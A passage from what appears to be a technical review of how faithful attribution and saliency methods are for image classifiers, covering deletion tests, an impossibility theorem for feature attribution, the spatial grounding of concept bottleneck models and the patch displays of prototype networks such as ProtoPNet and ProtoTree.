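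Hedström and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), propose two ways to repair the test. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. They report that both versions give more reliable scores.

Passing a sanity check is a minimum requirement for trusting an attribution method. Grad-CAM passed the 2018 sanity checks, but *When Explanations Lie* cites work by Viering and colleagues in which a slight change to a network's architecture could alter its Grad-CAM maps arbitrarily.

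### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test leaves the network alone and damages the image:

1. Divide the image into patches and rank them by their scores on the map.
2. Remove the highest-ranked patches, for example the top 5%, by painting them black.
3. Run the network on the damaged image and record its confidence in the class.
4. Repeat until no patches remain, plot the confidence at each step, and measure the area under the curve.

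In a deletion test, a smaller area under the confidence curve is better, because removing the most important patches should lower the confidence quickly. Suppose an image has three patches and the network starts with a confidence of 0.9. If deleting patches in the order given by one map lowers the confidence to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1, the area is 0.33. If another map's order gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the area is 0.63, so the first map is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked patches first, so a larger area is better.

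The third step is the weak point. The network's confidence may fall just because the damaged image is out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data), as with the grey square over the wing. The replacement can also act as evidence. If the concept is "black wing", painting the wing black might raise the score.

A network may lose accuracy on images with deleted pixels simply because it was never trained on such images. Hooker and colleagues introduced a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain) to address this problem. They delete the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels carried information about the label. Several attribution methods did little better on this benchmark than a random ranking, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in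 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*.

Retraining on the damaged images makes them familiar to the network, but it also produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original network recognises crows only by their wings, and a faithful map leads the researcher to delete the wings. The new network can learn to use the beaks instead, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring which pixels are useful in the data than which pixels the original network used. The deleted region can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped patch of uniform colour still shows the shape of the bird. Poolpol and colleagues note that later work found that such fixed-value replacements distort the results, and that the ROAD method was designed to keep the altered images closer to the original distribution.

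### How the replacement changes the result

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network is a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and combines them by attention. They ranked patches by several attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, and deleted them from 116 test scans in four ways. Three of these overwrote the patch with a fixed value: black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, prevents the network from attending to the patch, which removes it from the calculation. These are the areas under some of the deletion curves:

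| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients for the class, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. With black patches, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random order and the other two methods did barely better. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to strong out-of-distribution effects, since black patches seem to disrupt the network wherever they fall. With attention masking, all three methods did clearly better than the random order.

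In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first and second, or tied for first, under all four ways of replacing a deleted patch. The paper's conclusion that rankings depend strongly on how one deletes a patch is therefore broader than the results support. The choice of replacement had a larger effect on whether the methods looked any better than chance, which is a more serious problem for a researcher who wants to know whether a map is evidence at all.

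The comparison between attention and gradients also depended on whether Grad-CAM's maps were averaged over classes. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, while raw attention weights are the same for every class. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area was 0.336, better than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer, its area rose to 0.475, which is worse than attention and close to random.

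The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that faithfulness concerns what a network computes, whether or not its answers are right. They accept, though, that the ranking of methods may not hold for stronger networks. Attention masking, which they consider the most principled replacement, also cannot be used on convolutional networks without attention, such as ProtoPNet.

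### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the proof Oh cites about attribution doing no better than guessing. The proof covers every method that is both complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, have both properties.

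Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. The output might follow a curve g₀, which rises, or a curve g₁, which falls. The user sees only the attribution and has to choose. Let Spec be the probability of choosing g₀ when g₀ is correct, and Sens the probability of choosing g₁ when g₁ is correct, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then

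Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has Spec = Sens = 0.5, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image nearly always does. The class of possible models must also include functions that follow either curve near the input and bend as required elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second requirement.

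An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.2. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both models give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But within δ of the input, A is rising and B is falling. If the user responds to a score of 1 by choosing "falling" with probability p, then Sens is at most p and Spec is at most 1 − p. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such a pair exists for any two behaviours the user might want to distinguish.

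The plain gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes these two models. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user can always tell from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to a feature for small enough changes, but this guarantee does not extend to larger ones. Grad-CAM also falls outside the theorem, since its scores need not add up to the change in output, but falling outside the theorem does not make it reliable.

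The theorem also describes only the worst case. It shows that an attribution guarantees nothing without further assumptions, but attributions can still be right, and for a linear model most methods give the right answer. Trained networks might also be more regular than the constructed examples. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether each attribution correctly predicted if raising the feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

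In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel. Checking whether a map falls on a wing involves hundreds of pixels together, and a map could be wrong about most individual pixels but right about the region. The theorem also covers groups of features, so Integrated Gradients has no guarantee for a whole wing either, but the near-chance results for pixels don't establish its error rate for wings.

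Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. This works for any model whose output cannot change too abruptly, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a given size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

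### Several explanations for one model

The theorem concerns different models that share an attribution, but a single model can also have several incompatible explanations. Méloux and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, about attempts to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a network. They trained small networks on simple logical functions, where they could search the possible explanations exhaustively. Several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, a single part could support several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could match the network's internal states. They also consider the reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model.

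The same thing can happen with a concept score. Suppose the "black wing" score is the larger of two numbers, one computed from the wing and one from the head, and both equal 1 for a particular crow. Either part is enough to produce the score, so a map that highlights only the head is correct but incomplete. Covering just the wing or just the head would not change the score.

Retraining adds another source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where complete means that every pair of features is ordered. This is because equally accurate models can rely on correlated features in different proportions. If one trained network relies more on the wing and another more on the head, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, while a stable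 ranking has to be wrong about one of the networks or leave the pair unranked. A method can still be right about one particular network, but a map from a single training run is poor evidence about which features CBMs in general rely on.

### Reliable for which question?

Sarpong and Commey defend attribution by arguing that each known failure occurs when someone uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for. Methods that cover parts of the image, for example, rely on the network's response to unfamiliar inputs, and no attribution method automatically supports a causal conclusion. On this view, a gradient of zero for a feature on the flat part of a function is correct, because a tiny change to that feature would have no effect.

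The defence is partly right. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation does not count against the plain gradient, and a theorem about complete methods does not count against Grad-CAM. But the defence also requires researchers to show that their method answers their question, and this is often doubtful for concept bottlenecks. For example, Integrated Gradients with the usual black baseline gives zero attribution to a truly black wing, just as Input×Gradient does to a black ball, so its map for a crow's "black wing" score will always look off target. A white baseline would fix this but create the same problem for white wings. Sarpong and Commey therefore want papers to report choices such as the baseline, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a wing has no attribution because the network did not use it or because of how the method calculates attribution.

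## What do saliency maps show about concept bottleneck models?

Margeloiu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that concept bottleneck models (CBMs) do not learn what their designers intend. Later papers cite the work mainly for its saliency maps, on which the evidence for a wing concept spreads over the whole bird. But one of its experiments, which uses no attribution method, is much more convincing than the maps.

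### Evidence that needs no saliency map

The experiment uses the knee X-ray task, with 36,369 images and ten concepts that doctors use to grade arthritis. Margeloiu and colleagues trained CBMs with only one concept in the bottleneck. They compared each with an "oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of the concept instead of the network's score. A single concept is a poor guide to the grade. If the score carried nothing but the concept, the CBM's errors should therefore be about as large as the oracle's. These are the root-mean-square errors in the predicted grade:

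| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model performs almost as well with one concept as with all ten. Predicting the grade from any single true concept gives an error of at least 0.59, yet every one-concept joint model reaches 0.50 or less. The model's concept score must therefore carry information about the grade that the concept itself does not contain. Margeloiu and colleagues explain that a concept usually takes only a few values, while the score that represents it can be any number. Joint training rewards the network for using this extra range to encode more about the grade. The size of this effect depends on λ, the weight of the concept error, which they set to 1 for this task.

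The sequential and independent models, whose training offers no such reward, stay close to the oracle. Even so, the sequential model has a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and ties on the tenth. Perhaps a score between two values of a concept gives the label predictor information that the rounded true value does not.

This experiment shows what information the joint score contains, but not which part of the image that information comes from. The score could contain extra information about the grade even if it came entirely from the part of the knee that the concept refers to.

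Margeloiu and colleagues also used Integrated Gradients to find which concepts matter for each bird species. They scored how well these attributions agreed between models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The score was 0.47 for the oracle and the sequential model, 0.24 for the oracle and the joint model, and 0.07 for the sequential and joint models. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the models use concepts as proxies for the label.

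The attribution method probably did not cause the low agreement. If a single linear layer maps concepts to species, as in the bird model of Koh and colleagues, Integrated Gradients multiplies each concept's weight by the difference between its score and the baseline, which is exactly that concept's contribution. The conclusion is still doubtful because many of the 112 bird concepts occur together, so two linear layers can divide the weight between them quite differently and still make the same predictions.

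A further claim that people cannot reliably correct a joint model's concepts rests on results from Koh and colleagues. The paper's text describes joint and sequential models as worse than independent ones in this respect, but the accompanying figure's caption describes them as better.

### Maps of wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to trace concept scores back to the pixels of bird photographs. The dataset splits "wing pattern" into separate yes-or-no concepts for solid, spotted and striped wings, so they made a map for each and averaged the three. The averaged map covered the entire bird in both the joint and independent models. For "leg color", they tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and none of them highlighted the leg. All the photographs came from the training set, and both models had predicted their concepts correctly.

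These misses show that the scores are poorly grounded, the maps are unfaithful, or both, but they don't show which. Using three gradient-based methods instead of one adds little. Averaging the maps may also have blurred them. If a bird has striped wings, two of the three maps explain scores for patterns the bird does not have, and it is unclear what a faithful map of an absent pattern should highlight. Margeloiu and colleagues show example pictures but do not count how often the maps miss.

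They also suspect that saliency methods may be "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks". They leave this caution out of the abstract, where they conclude that concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space". If the suspicion is right, the maps are weak evidence for that conclusion.

Comparing the joint and independent models is more useful than looking at either map alone. In the knee experiment, the joint model's scores contained a lot of extra label information and the independent model's contained very little, but the wing maps look much the same for both. Joint training is therefore unlikely to be the reason the maps spread over the bird. The remaining explanations are the saliency methods or something both models share, such as labels that are identical for every bird of a species.

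*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) reports a similar problem with classifiers that detect concepts inside an already trained network. Some of its saliency maps for a concept about the bird's breast highlight pixels outside the breast. Different kinds of model could give the same result because saliency methods are flawed, or because the rest of a bird in the dataset predicts what its breast looks like.

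Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the exercise with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on four CBMs they trained on the bird photographs, with concept accuracies between 95% and 97%. Relevance again spread over the whole bird, and strong values appeared most often at the eyes. Concepts with similar scores had similar maps. For example, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" both scored above 0.99 for a Bewick's wren and produced almost the same map.

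The dataset marks each body part with a point instead of an outline, so Furby and colleagues measured the distance from the brightest pixel of a map to the point for the named part. With LRP the average distance was about 100 pixels, a third of the width of the image. The distance was about the same with the plain gradient and roughly a third larger with Integrated Gradients. All the maps explain the same network, so the extra distance for Integrated Gradients comes from the attribution method. The brightest pixel is also an unreliable measure, because gradient maps contain many isolated bright pixels.

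Furby and colleagues infer from the similar maps that the network uses the same features to predict different concepts. Their version of LRP weakens this inference because it passes back only positive contributions in the seven convolutional layers nearest the pixels. *When Explanations Lie* found that such altered backward passes can lose information about the later layers, so maps for different concepts could look alike even if the network computed the concepts differently.

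LRP is more reliable for the step from concepts to species, which is a single linear layer in these models, so LRP multiplies each concept's score by its weight. In the independent model and one of the two joint models, only concepts predicted as present counted in favour of the species. In the sequential model and the other joint model, concepts predicted as absent often counted in favour and those predicted as present often counted against, and Furby and colleagues do not settle why.

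The species-level labels are a suspected cause of the spread-out maps, because a network trained on them doesn't need to detect whether a concept is visible in a particular photograph. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) tested this idea on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The maps for all concepts were very similar when labels were assigned per class, but differed from concept to concept when labels were assigned per image. Even with per-image labels, the maps for several concepts fell outside the region that experts had marked.

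This contrast between two models is better evidence than a map of one model. A method that only traced the outlines of an X-ray would give similar maps for both models, so the contrast suggests that the maps depend on what training changed. It does not show that either set of maps locates the evidence correctly.

### Localisation scores in CBM-Bench

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) scored six kinds of CBM instead of showing example pictures. One is the plain CBM. CEM represents each concept by 16 numbers instead of one, and MCBM adds random noise to each concept's score during training. The other three, AR-CBM and two versions of SCBM, pass only yes-or-no concept values to the label predictor. The researchers trained every model three times on each of three datasets: CUB, which contains bird photographs; PartImageNet, with 40 part concepts such as "car side mirror";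 and Pascal-Part, with 89 part concepts.

Their main localisation score is the Energy Pointing Game (EPG). Let A⁺(p) be the attribution of pixel p with negative values set to zero, and let M(p) be 1 if the pixel lies inside the marked region and 0 otherwise. Then

EPG = Σₚ M(p)·A⁺(p) / Σₚ A⁺(p)

If the positive attributions in a map add up to 50, and 20 of that lies inside the region, the score is 0.4. Alshami and colleagues computed the score with three attribution methods. These are the results on CUB:

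| Attribution method | CBM | CEM | MCBM | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.280 | 0.403 | 0.260 | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.344 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.525 | 0.646 | 0.684 | 0.663 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.219 | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.271 | 0.293 | 0.258 |

The share of evidence inside the region depends more on the attribution method than on the model. For the plain CBM, it is about a quarter with Grad-CAM and about two thirds with Guided Grad-CAM. MCBM ranks last among the six models with both of these methods but ties for first with Input×Gradient.

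Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two methods agree on the order of the models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Calculated from the table, the correlation is 0.54 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, 0.06 between Input×Gradient and Grad-CAM, and 0.12 between Input×Gradient and Guided Grad-CAM. The paper's appendix gives 0.54, −0.03 and −0.03 for the same pairs. The small difference disappears if MCBM was slightly ahead of SCBM-A before rounding. In either case, the order under Input×Gradient barely predicts the order under the other two methods.

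The three correlations are 0.77, 0.54 and 0.54 on PartImageNet, and 0.94, −0.37 and −0.26 on Pascal-Part. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the 0.94 does. That correlation is between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which is Grad-CAM multiplied by another map, so the two were bound to agree somewhat.

Guided Grad-CAM also gives the highest scores for every model on every dataset, but it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests and tends to trace outlines in the photograph. In a picture of a bird against a smooth sky, most outlines belong to the bird, so a map of outlines could score well whatever the network had learned. Scoring a network with random weights the same way would show how much of the 0.65 comes from the photographs alone.

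One result holds for all three methods. Every model scores lower on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB. But the marked regions are also smaller there, and this alone would lower the scores. A completely even map, with the same value at every pixel, has an EPG equal to the share of the image that the region covers. The paper lists these shares for the training images, so we can compare the even map with the average over the six models:

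| Dataset | Even map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| PartImageNet | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The datasets fall in the same order under the even map, so the order is not evidence that the models ground concepts worse on the part datasets. The distance from the even map is more informative. On CUB, the Grad-CAM maps put almost three times as much evidence inside the region as the even map does. On Pascal-Part, they put only slightly more there than the even map, and Input×Gradient puts no more. Either the models hardly use the named parts, or these maps cannot locate parts so small.

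Grad-CAM's coarse grid makes the second explanation plausible. For the type of network and image size used here, its map has 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 2% of the image. A car's side mirror covers 0.47% of the image on average. Even a map with all its weight in the correct cell would score only about 0.23 for a mirror of that size.

The CUB scores have a different problem. The dataset marks body parts with points, not outlines, and the only CUB region sizes the paper lists are for whole birds. If the formula uses those regions, a map for "black wing" that falls entirely on the head gets a perfect score. The CUB results would then measure whether the evidence lies on the bird, not whether wing concepts come from wings.

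Alshami and colleagues conclude that CBMs have weak spatial grounding across attribution methods and measures. Semantic coherence, one of their three measures of grounding, also depends on attribution maps because it compares the regions they highlight in different images. Only SUB, which changes an attribute in the photograph and checks whether the concept score changes accordingly, does not use attribution maps.

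This dependence on the attribution method carries over into intervention risk, a summary score that is meant to measure the risk of correcting a model's concepts. The score adds information leakage, 1 − EPG and a penalty for overlapping concepts. On CUB, switching from Grad-CAM to Input×Gradient for the same models changes the EPG term from favouring the plain CBM over MCBM by 0.02 to favouring MCBM by 0.07.

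### A measure replaced because it disagreed

Alshami and colleagues also studied CBMs that discover their own concepts without human labels. A discovered concept is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as beaks and car wheels, which makes it hard to name. An existing measure of this, the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score (CPE), uses the 15 images that score highest for a concept, cropped to the regions that an attribution map highlights. A vision-language model describes each crop in a few words, and the CPE is higher when the descriptions vary more.

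CPE rated two models, CFM and MSAE, among the most polysemantic, which contradicted the results and user studies that the models' developers had published. Alshami and colleagues attributed the conflict to technical limitations of CPE and proposed the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS). VPS uses an image network called DINOv2 to represent the highlighted regions as lists of numbers, then checks whether they form separate clusters. CFM and MSAE rank best under VPS. Two *CBM-Bench* authors had also helped develop CFM.

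Alshami and colleagues give two reasons for the switch that do not depend on which model performs best. The first is that the same words can describe things that look different, but this would make CPE too low, and they complain that it is too high. The second is that cutting out regions at a fixed threshold produces misleading fragments. This could explain the conflict, since a language model might describe fragments of one thing in many ways.

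The user studies partly justify the switch. Whether a set of image patches has one meaning depends partly on what people see, so human judgement is relevant here in a way that it is not for faithfulness. Alshami and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 45 people judged 60 concepts. Both measures correlated with the participants' judgements, VPS at 0.51 and CPE at 0.18.

The reported p-values are 0.023 for the larger correlation and 0.002 for the smaller, which cannot both be right if the two correlations use the same number of data points. Under the usual test, the first p-value would correspond to about 20 data points and the second to about 300, so the correlations may not be comparable. Alshami and colleagues also note that the p-values do not establish a difference between the measures.

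This kind of user study cannot validate the attribution maps, because participants saw regions that the maps had highlighted and judged whether those regions showed the same thing. If a map highlighted beaks while the network relied on the background, people would still agree that the concept meant "beak". The study also used the models' own maps for CFM and one other model, but maps from a version of LRP for MSAE and the remaining two, so differences between the models may partly come from differences between the maps.

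### Training a model to produce better maps

Researchers can also train a model to do well on a measure, instead of choosing a suitable one. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces LCBM, a CBM that learns concepts without human labels. A language model writes the list of concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image, estimates which concepts belong to each patch of a photograph. LCBM uses these estimates to learn a map of where each concept should be. A training penalty then pushes LCBM's own evidence for the concept towards that map.

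As its measure of the network's own evidence, the penalty uses what is in effect the Grad-CAM map for the concept, with the negative values left in. Jeon and colleagues then evaluated LCBM with Grad-CAM, against two earlier models that they had not trained with this penalty. They called a cell bright if it reached half of the map's maximum, and compared the bright area with points and boxes that people had marked on 300 bird photographs:

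| Result on CUB | LfCBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright area contains the marked point | 65% | 54% | 72% |
| Share of the marked box that is bright | 38% | 31% | 51% |
| Overlap divided by the combined area | 28% | 23% | 30% |
| Concept score left after blacking out the box | 87% | 90% | 79% |

LCBM scores best on every row, but part of its lead comes from larger bright areas. If we treat the averages as describing one typical image, LCBM's bright area is about 1.2 times the size of the marked box and LfCBM's is about 0.7 times. A larger area is more likely to contain a given point. On the overlap measure, which penalises excess area, LCBM's lead over LfCBM shrinks to less than two percentage points.

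People marked the points and boxes independently, so training on nearly the same map that the test uses is not strictly circular. Grad-CAM is also unusually trustworthy for LCBM. The model averages each feature over the grid and takes a weighted sum, so the map's values, including the negative ones, add up exactly to the concept score, apart from a constant, and correctly show how much each cell contributes.

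Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a feature in a ResNet50, the kind of network LCBM uses, can depend on most or all of the image. Evidence in a cell therefore need not come from the pixels at that location. The penalty rewards LCBM for having its evidence in the wing cell, but the network could satisfy it by carrying information from the head to that cell. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since 79% of the concept score remains when the marked part is blacked out. It does not prove it, because black boxes are unlike anything in the training photographs.

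A model can localise concepts well and still have other faults. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026), joint training produced maps that pointed to the right part more often than sequential training did, but the paper recommends sequential training when concept values must accurately reflect the attributes they name. The knee experiment suggests why. A jointly trained model's concept score can contain a lot of information about the label, whichever part of the image the score comes from. Developers can raise localisation scores further by training on outlines of the parts, as *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) does.

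### Locating a concept without an attribution method

Saralajew and colleagues avoided attribution by changing the network. Their model scores overlapping patches of 33 × 33 pixels separately and uses the highest patch score as the score for the concept. Nothing outside that patch contributes to its score, so its position is known exactly. They trained one version on species-level labels and another on the original labels for each photograph, without telling either where the body parts were. They then checked how often the winning patch lay within about 34 pixels of the named part, in images 224 pixels wide:

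| Part named by the concept | Species-level labels | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species-level labels, the model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which helps identify the species. Labels for each photograph weakened this shortcut considerably, though tails and legs remained hard to locate.

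A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. It measured how often the winning patch for one concept lay closer to that concept's part than to the other part. Guessing would be right half the time. The model trained on species-level labels was right in 51.9% of cases, and the model trained on better labels was right in 56.9%, which is still not far above chance.

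These results support the explanation that Furby and colleagues proposed, and doubts about saliency maps cannot undermine them. The results still have limits. The test identifies the patch with the highest score, but another patch may have scored almost as high, in which case removing the top patch would hardly change the concept score. The test also counts only concepts that were present and that the model predicted correctly.

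Saralajew and colleagues excluded ordinary CBMs from this test because their features mix information from the whole image. An ordinary CBM can combine part of the wing with the shape of the head, which a model limited to small patches cannot do. The 80% and 18% in the table therefore do not measure how strongly Margeloiu and colleagues' CBMs relied on the head.

For ordinary CBMs, Saralajew and colleagues offer an indirect argument based on the labels. Species-level labels and labels for individual photographs agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A network that predicted only what each photograph shows should match the species-level labels about that often, but a joint CBM trained on the species-level labels matched them 94.8% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes by the workers who labelled the photographs, so a perfect observer might well exceed 82%, but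 restricting the comparison to labels the workers were certain about raises the agreement only to 84%. When a branch hides a bird's legs, a network can predict their colour correctly only from the rest of the picture.

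## Do prototype networks look at the image parts they display?

A prototype network displays part of the photograph next to the part of a training image that it resembles. The network compares lists of numbers, and a separate step turns the result into these pictures. The pictures may therefore need checking, even though they seem to make a saliency map unnecessary. To test whether they show the parts of the images that the network used, researchers have compared them with attribution maps and have altered the images and the prototypes.

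### From photograph to displayed patch

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, set out how ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, work:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers in each cell.
2. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The model computes the squared distance d between the prototype and every cell, by squaring the differences between the two lists and adding them up.
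3. The model turns each distance into a similarity score, which is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)) in ProtoPNet, where ε is a tiny constant, and e⁻ᵈ in ProtoTree.
4. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest score on the grid.
5. ProtoPNet computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. ProtoTree uses them to find a path through a decision tree to a prediction.

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match (d = 0) scores 9.2 in ProtoPNet and 1 in ProtoTree. At d = 0.01, ProtoPNet's score halves to 4.6, while ProtoTree's falls only to 0.99. The same small disturbance can therefore look serious in ProtoPNet and negligible in ProtoTree.

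A training step called projection ties each prototype to a real photograph by replacing the prototype with the list of numbers from the nearest grid cell of a training image.

To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, smoothing between cells, and crops the image to the area containing the top 5% of values. ProtoTree sets every cell except the winning one to zero before enlarging. Each model displays the prototype's own patch the same way it displays a match.

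The predictions do not depend on this display, which is in effect an attribution method. It assumes that each cell gets its information from the pixels at the same position in the photograph.

### Why one grid cell can depend on the whole image

A convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, often 3 × 3. After two such layers, a value depends on at least 5 × 5 pixels. This region, called the receptive field, grows with depth. According to *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023), it reaches the whole image after a few layers in the networks that ProtoPNet commonly uses.

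A tiny network proves that the display can point to the wrong place. The image has 3 × 3 pixels, and only the top-left one is bright. Each of two layers copies the value diagonally above and to the left of a position and ignores the other neighbouring values. The first layer moves the bright value to the centre, and the second moves it to the bottom-right cell of a 2 × 2 grid. Enlarging this grid highlights the bottom-right of the image, although only the top-left pixel had any effect.

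Trained networks do not necessarily shift information this far. The example shows only that the architecture does not guarantee a correct display, so researchers have to measure how inaccurate the displays are in trained networks.

### A yellow square on the stop signs

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) replaced the enlarged grid with Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that explains one prototype's similarity score. PRP assigns the whole score to the winning cell and divides it among the numbers in that cell, in inverse proportion to their squared differences from the prototype. If a cell had only two numbers, with squared differences of 0.1 and 0.3, they would get 75% and 25% of the score. LRP then passes these shares back through the convolutional network to the pixels.

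The division rule is a choice, as in other attribution methods. It gives a lot of credit to any number that is similar in both lists, even if it is near zero in both because neither patch contains the feature. In the convolutional layers, PRP passes back only positive contributions, as in the LRP maps of Furby and colleagues, so maps for different prototypes may look more alike than they should.

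To test the built-in display, Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square, resembling a post-it note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. A ProtoPNet trained on these images recognised 100% of test stop signs that had the square and 6.5% of those without it. The model relied on the square, but none of the displays for its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted it, though two seemed to cover part of it.

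Removing those two prototypes cut the accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%. Refitting the final layer then raised it to 88.8%, compared with 38.2% on signs without the square. The remaining prototypes must therefore have contained information about the square that a person relying on the display would have missed.

Another model was trained on data in which 15% of the stop signs had the square and a "speed limit" label. It recognised only 1.0% of stop signs with the square. One speed-limit prototype seemed to show the square, but removing that prototype raised accuracy on these signs to just 6.5%. The PRP maps highlight the square for almost all the speed-limit prototypes.

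The accuracy results support the indication from PRP that several prototypes respond to the square, but not that nearly all of them do. A method that highlighted the square for every prototype, whatever the prototype had learned, would have looked equally successful. In a third model, with the square on half of the training stop signs, PRP highlighted it for all ten stop-sign prototypes. Accuracy cannot confirm that all ten respond to the square, because the model recognised 94.6% of stop signs without it.

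### How many prototypes show only background?

Xu-Darme and colleagues used PRP for the opposite purpose, to test whether prototypes that seem to show background really do. They trained ProtoTree on the bird photographs in CUB, and ProtoPNet on the same photographs cropped to the bird. For each prototype, they selected the 2% of pixels that a method ranked highest. If less than 5% of this selection lay on the bird, they counted the prototype as background. They did the same for the matching patches in test photographs. These are the shares that each method placed on background, for models with a ResNet50 network:

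| | Built-in display | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, prototypes | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, test patches | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, prototypes | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoPNet, test patches | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |

The 0.5% in the first row is a single prototype. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that the built-in display creates a false impression of bias.

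They chose between the methods with a deletion test that blackened up to 2% of the image, in steps of 0.1%, and measured the similarity score at the original winning cell. The area under the similarity curve is scaled so that 200 means no effect. For ProtoTree's prototypes on CUB, the areas were 196 for the built-in display, 181 for SmoothGrad × input and 153 for PRP.

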